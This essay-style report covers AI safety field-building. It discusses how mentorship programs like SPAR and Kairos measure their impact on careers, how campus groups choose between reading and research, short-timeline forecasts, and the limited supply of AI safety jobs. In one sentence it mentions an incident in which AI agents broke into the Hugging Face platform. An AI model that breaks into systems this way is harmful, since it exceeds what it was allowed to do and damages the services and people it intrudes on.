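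Programs also choose which successes to advertise. SPAR quotes one former mentee who received an offer for an AI safety role at Google during the program and started the job as it ended. She felt that SPAR had given her great experience and had no doubt helped. It may well have, but someone who could get such an offer before finishing a three-month part-time project was probably already a strong candidate when she applied to SPAR.

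Kairos acknowledges that it is harder to be sure what its programs caused, but it thinks they deserve most of the credit for a large fraction of the 80 jobs. Its reasons are that it works with people at an early stage, many of them had been in no other AI safety program, and it surveys participants before and after. Its account doesn't include the survey results. The fact that many participants had been in no other program is limited evidence, because someone SPAR turned away might have joined AI Safety Camp instead. Surveys of this kind can also have the same problem as the one at British Columbia.

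A newer difficulty is that interest in AI safety is rising quickly for reasons unrelated to Kairos. SPAR's applications rose from 2,400 to 6,000 in six months, and many applicants to Kairos and similar organizations mention recent events, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos model or the incident in which AI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Kairos also believes that its most promising participants now start to have an impact within about five to nine months, rather than the one to three years it once estimated. It mainly attributes this to a stronger sense of urgency, which has led some people to drop out of university or leave well-paid jobs. A survey would therefore probably show people becoming more committed over three months even if their program did nothing.

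Readers of Kairos's announcement also questioned whether a job in the field is always a gain. One asked how Kairos would keep the people it trains from helping AI companies move faster. A campus organizer answered that safety is so much more neglected than capabilities (work on making AI more powerful) that training one researcher of each kind would be worthwhile, and that Kairos's ratio was surely much better. The first reader was not convinced, and wanted a program that encourages people to leave jobs where they are making things worse. A count of jobs can't settle this disagreement, although Kairos tries to include only organizations that it thinks share its aims.

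SPAR could address the selection problem by tracking some rejected applicants. It has rejected thousands, many of whom must have narrowly missed a place. If they entered the field nearly as often as the mentees who narrowly got in, SPAR's counterfactual effect on careers would be small, at least for applicants near the cutoff. SPAR could go further and choose randomly among applicants whom a mentor rates equally, though mentors might not like it.

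None of the organizers' accounts from Berkeley, Oxford or Kairos describes such a comparison. The stakes are higher now that the funder Coefficient Giving has committed $50 million to Kairos over two years. Kairos is piloting Talent Commons, a database of program participants and job applicants who agree to be included, and hopes the database can eventually help track what such programs achieve. If enough rejected applicants agree, Kairos will have the comparison group it has lacked.

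## Should every campus group run research, and when should students start?

Campus group organizers have to decide every semester whether to run research projects and which students should join them, so they can't wait for that comparison. They have disagreed about both questions since 2022.

### Should students read first?

Clymer wanted groups to offer research from the start, because he thought ambitious students cared more about experience than discussion. An Oxford organizer replied that Oxford deliberately ran its projects after a reading fellowship. Many machine learning students want research experience, so a group that offers it to anyone might attract mostly people interested in capabilities and spend its effort training people who go on to make AI more powerful.

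Something like this seems to have happened at Harvard and MIT, where one organizer reported that many students who were drawn to the research program were excited about AI but didn't care much about safety. He saw some benefit in this, because the group had a chance to persuade people who would otherwise have gone into capabilities work. But he also liked that the standard reading fellowship opens with several weeks on safety, so students who aren't interested can leave before the group has taught them much machine learning.

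Clymer suggested requiring students to take a research training course before joining a project. The course would have to prepare them properly, so relabeling the existing reading fellowship would be misleading. Students would read technical papers and do coding assignments. Organizers would learn how much each student cared about safety and could consider this when choosing people for projects. He also thought a group's social life might do the most to make students care about safety, if members often talked about AI risk and invited safety researchers to dinner.

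Clymer conceded a lot here, since his students would still take a course before doing research. The remaining disagreement is mostly about what the course should contain. A technical course is probably a worse filter than a discussion course. People who only want a machine learning job get little from eight weeks of discussing AI risk, and many of them will drop out. They have more reason to finish eight weeks of coding assignments, which teach what they want to learn, and if a research place depends on seeming worried about AI, they have a reason to seem worried.

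Training a student for a semester who then leaves AI safety hardly changes how fast AI advances, because someone good enough for a research project could usually learn the same skills in an ordinary lab or a club like ML@Berkeley. The bigger loss is the mentor's time, which could have gone to a student who would have stayed in the field.

Berkeley let newcomers start a project immediately if they took its AI safety course in the same semester, according to SPAR's *Supervised Program for Alignment Research*. This ensured every participant heard the arguments, but it did not address the Oxford organizer's worry, since a student who found the arguments unconvincing in week six would already be halfway through the project.

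A reader of the Berkeley report also warned against inferring much from a student's bad results. This is a problem for Clymer's plan to invest in the students who do well, particularly if some start with almost no preparation.

Organizers from 13 groups compared notes on such questions in 2024. In June, 13 current and prospective organizers from nine universities held a virtual meeting. Over the next two months, organizers at seven universities wrote short accounts of how their groups worked. Then, in August, around 15 organizers voted on 21 claims at OASIS, a workshop for people who run AI safety groups, and discussed eight of them. Four of the votes bear on research:

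| Claim | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Research projects are generally a good activity after the introductory course | 7 | 5 |
| Even introductory fellowships should have hands-on content, such as writing code | 2.5 | 7 |
| Groups should select participants for talent over motivation | 3 | 9 |
| Machine learning bootcamps demand too much of students to be worth running | 3.5 | 5 |

(The half votes presumably came from people who were torn.)

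Most of these organizers would have sided with Oxford. They did not want to choose people mainly for talent or include coding in the introductory course, though they were less sure after talking about it. Their published summary lists hands-on content as beneficial but marks this as uncertain. Coding might attract students who like to get things done, but some organizers had found that few people finished exercises set as homework. A group could also attract such students by putting its members' projects on its website, without changing the introductory course.

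### Who should run the projects?

The vote of seven to five would have been a tie if one person had switched sides. The question was whether students should do research after an introductory course, so an organizer could have voted yes while thinking that someone else should run the projects.

Groups that tried in-house research had "at most mixed success". Some organizers argued that a campus group isn't the best place to learn basic research skills unless it has highly skilled graduate students, and that universities often give undergraduates better first projects. Organizers broadly agreed that groups should send members to SPAR, MARS or MATS and use the time saved for things only a local group can do. MARS (Mentorship for Alignment Researchers), which Cambridge AI Safety Hub runs, is remote apart from a week in Cambridge (Cambridge AI Safety Hub, 2026).

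In-house research is difficult because each student gets little of a mentor's time. If a researcher gives a team one hour a week, that is 20 minutes per student in a team of three and 12 minutes in a team of five. Over a 12-week project, each student gets about two and a half to four hours.

Students working on the same problem can share a mentor's whole hour, and the Harvard and MIT organizer thought an hour a week with a group was plenty. But he estimated that his own groups had only one to three students on each project. Beginners also tend to get stuck between meetings, on a broken script or a misread paper, and can lose most of a week to something a more experienced person would fix in ten minutes. A team that gets so little of its mentor's time needs someone else to ask for help.

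Sending students to SPAR avoids this problem, but only for those who get in, and most applicants don't. In fall 2025, according to SPAR's *Advice for applying*, 13% of people who applied to one or two projects were accepted onto one, compared with 20% of those who applied to three to five and 33% of those who applied to six to ten. The most popular project had 249 applications and the least popular had five, so good advice on where to apply can improve a student's odds.

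Members of Georgia Tech's AI safety group had helped build SPAR, but in *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building* they complained that programs like it quickly filled up with applicants. The group had long struggled to offer research itself because no professor at the university was actively interested in AI safety, and only its most involved members, mostly organizers, had done any research. In 2025 it tried having Georgia Tech faculty serve as mentors and experienced organizers as research managers. More than 30 students responded to its call that April, and six projects ran over the summer.

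An organizer at the University of Chicago commented that the group there also used experienced organizers as research managers, and that this had worked well overall. The projects usually still needed an outside mentor but did not take much of the mentor's time. The commenter thought local projects were most useful for students like an impressive first-year with no research experience, who would have a fairly low chance of getting into SPAR. Giving such students their first project was one of the most valuable things the Chicago group did, and could bring them about a year closer to being qualified for a job at a safety organization.

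Georgia Tech's organizers were not so sure. They guessed that fewer than 5% of the new undergraduates who came to them wanting to do research had no previous exposure to technical research. They wanted to keep places for the best people and put them on strong teams, and they thought the real gain came from a student's first published work on AI safety. This may be true at Georgia Tech but not at Chicago. The 5% estimate also covers only students who came forward, and those who have never done research may not think they are allowed to.

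A year later, Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative reported on six projects for which the organizers had supplied the ideas, formed the teams and mentored the students. It is unclear whether these were the six from the summer of 2025. The organizers expected only two to produce anything publishable, and both had taken far longer than they should have. The main reason was that neither the students nor the organizers had enough time. Joining had also been too easy, so people could sign up and then do very little.

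The group also tried to help students find mentors elsewhere. Students who had finished the reading fellowship looked through SPAR's list of projects, picked a few mentors, proposed ideas and did one- to two-week research sprints. The organizers offered to help them contact the mentors, but no one went on to pursue a project independently.

Getting beginners ready for SPAR is also hard. SPAR advises technical applicants to complete ARENA, a demanding curriculum for future alignment researchers, and to try something like replicating a paper. Georgia Tech ran groups in which students worked through ARENA-style material together and could ask for help. Two of the roughly 40 participants still work with the group. The organizers concluded that a demanding curriculum doesn't work with so little contact, and replaced it with self-contained workshops of two to three hours.

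The organizers had more success with faculty. Meetings with about eight new professors led to several projects, including a collaboration with the interpretability company Goodfire. In April 2026, a Georgia Tech news article described a PhD student, Glenn Matlin, who had recruited many undergraduates from the group for his own projects and thought of the group as "a third lab". A first-year student had begun working with a faculty member on predicting protein structures through connections he made in the group. The project's connection to AI safety isn't obvious, but he was getting supervised research experience without the organizers having to supervise him.

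According to the article, the group's members had 13 papers at top conferences over two years. Some of these probably came from labs where the members would have worked anyway. Even so, introducing students to researchers already on campus looks more promising than having busy undergraduates mentor each other.

Employers also have reasons to care who the mentor was. In late 2025, MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in AI safety. They relied most on their own experience of working with a candidate or on a recommendation from someone whose judgment they trusted. Ordinary academic references helped little because, as one put it, "every professor says their students are brilliant". A student can learn a lot from a first project under a fellow student but won't get the kind of recommendation the interviewees relied on. A SPAR project with a known safety researcher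 might provide one.

Not every group should run research. A group with graduate students or faculty willing to supervise can place a few beginners with them, and make the program hard enough to join that people take it seriously. A group without such supervisors will usually do better to help its strongest members apply elsewhere, though many will be turned down.

### Is there still time to train beginners?

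A student who reads for a semester, does a first project and then applies to more selective programs may take years to become a researcher. *The Short Timelines Strategy for AI Safety University Groups* (2025) argues that groups may not have that long. It says "fieldbuilding is on a deadline" because human safety researchers will be largely obsolete once AI can do nearly all remote work. It recommends that groups prioritize graduate students and skilled researchers who could do something important within two to three years. It also recommends that they steer technically skilled students who can't do that toward AI governance, where there is less to learn before reaching the cutting edge, and that organizers who already do valuable research protect their own time.

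Georgia Tech's organizers came to a similar view that year. They estimated that a good first-year student would need at least two years to become skilled enough for industry, while most graduate students only had to redirect their research. They planned to spend less time training new undergraduates. Yet in the same report they advised groups to recruit first-years, who are often still undecided about their careers and can help run the group for longer. In spring 2026, 38 of the 68 people they accepted to their technical fellowship were undergraduates.

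The Chicago organizer estimated that a beginner needs three years or more to join a good safety organization, which is too long if AI progresses as fast as some people expect. But the organizer argued that a campus group can do much more good if there are at least five years left, so it should plan for that case even if it seems unlikely. Students who were most serious about having an impact soon tended to drop out of college, as three at Chicago had done. The organizer thought short timelines were much less likely than most other organizers did, and admitted that this bias was probably why they came up with such arguments.

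The forecasts have become much more worrying since that exchange. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) that a "superhuman AI researcher" would likely arrive in 2027 unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. They mean roughly that an AI company would rather rely on AI systems alone for its research than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Less than three months earlier, even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

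The main reason for the change was METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate (with a range of 1.3 to 3 times), and that perhaps 80% of the speedup was due to AI. Lifland and his coauthors published quickly and warned that their modeling might contain errors, but they thought these were very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions. Most of their simpler extrapolations also pointed to 2027, though one gave mid-2028. The 2025 argument had also cited Kokotajlo's forecasts, so this isn't entirely independent support for it.

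If they are right, a student who joins a reading fellowship now and needs three years will be ready in late 2029, about two years too late. Then the Chicago reply holds only if campus groups are much better at helping beginners than at helping anyone else. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 60% chance that human researchers will still matter in a year, when a graduate student could be ready, and a 20% chance that they will still matter in three years, when a beginner could be ready. An hour spent on the beginner would have to help three times as much as an hour spent on the graduate student to be equally worthwhile.

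The organizers who met in 2024 were very confident that graduate students are hard to attract and keep, so an hour spent on them may often achieve nothing. Some undergraduates also need much less than three years to learn the field. A commenter on the short-timelines argument wrote that people with little experience in AI safety have often produced some of its best work, and expected undergraduates to look more promising than graduate students over a two-year period. The AI Safety Seeding Initiative wrote in 2026 that it is not uncommon for top talent to go from vague interest to a full-time job in six to twelve months. It gave no numbers, and it was recruiting students to found new groups at the time. But a student who learns that fast could still be working in the field before the end of 2027, and a short project might be a good way to find them.

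The forecast also assumes that nobody slows AI down, although its authors want companies to do so. A long pause would give beginners time to finish their training, and the field would presumably want many more safety researchers to make use of the pause. This is probably the best argument for continuing to train beginners, but it depends on a political decision that campus groups can do little to bring about.

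### Will there be jobs for them?

Some people doubted the value of training many students even before timelines became so short. When several effective altruism groups were considering a shift to AI safety, one critic argued that fewer than 1% of members would ever get a job in the field. Recent hiring rounds at Anthropic and Redwood Research had attracted about 100 applicants for every place. The critic wanted organizers to recruit for specific jobs and leave most training to central programs.

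The 1% figure was too pessimistic. One person can apply for many jobs, so a 1% success rate in each hiring round does not mean that only 1% of people ever get hired. Another organizer replied that the job postings had few firm requirements and so attracted many unsuitable applicants. The organizer added that ordinary AI clubs do well even though good AI jobs are hard to get. Georgia Tech's group has since had what it called an outlier year, when it had 50 to 100 active members and placed more than 15 members in paid fellowships or full-time roles. Some of those fellowships will not lead to jobs, but the placement rate was still far above 1%.

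The critic was right that the field can't easily take in everyone who wants to join. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish technical research fellowships in 2026, and many of these programs accept fewer than 3% of applicants. MATS says 80% of its participants from before 2025 went on to work in AI safety, but MATS is unusually prestigious, and short or remote programs may have a lower rate.

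Organizations often have money to hire but nobody to supervise new people, so a cause can need more people than its organizations can take on. The hiring managers MATS Research interviewed said that each senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before quality suffers, so they hire people who need little help. Conor Barnes, who runs the job board of the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, made a similar point in a comment on *80,000 Hours says we need more people*.

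Campus research makes this shortage a little worse in the short run because it uses the time of the same senior people, and it helps in the long run only if some of the students go on to supervise others. AI may leave students less time to become supervisors. The people MATS Research interviewed expected to need fewer juniors for technical work within two to five years, as AI takes over more of it and the remaining work requires better judgment.

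*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that organizations struggle to find people for non-research jobs running programs and operations, particularly people who know the field well. Students who organize campus groups have already done some of this work. Georgia Tech's Parv Mahajan, for example, went from organizing to a research fellowship and then to a job as chief of staff at METR. Most organizers still want to be researchers, partly because research jobs tend to pay better.
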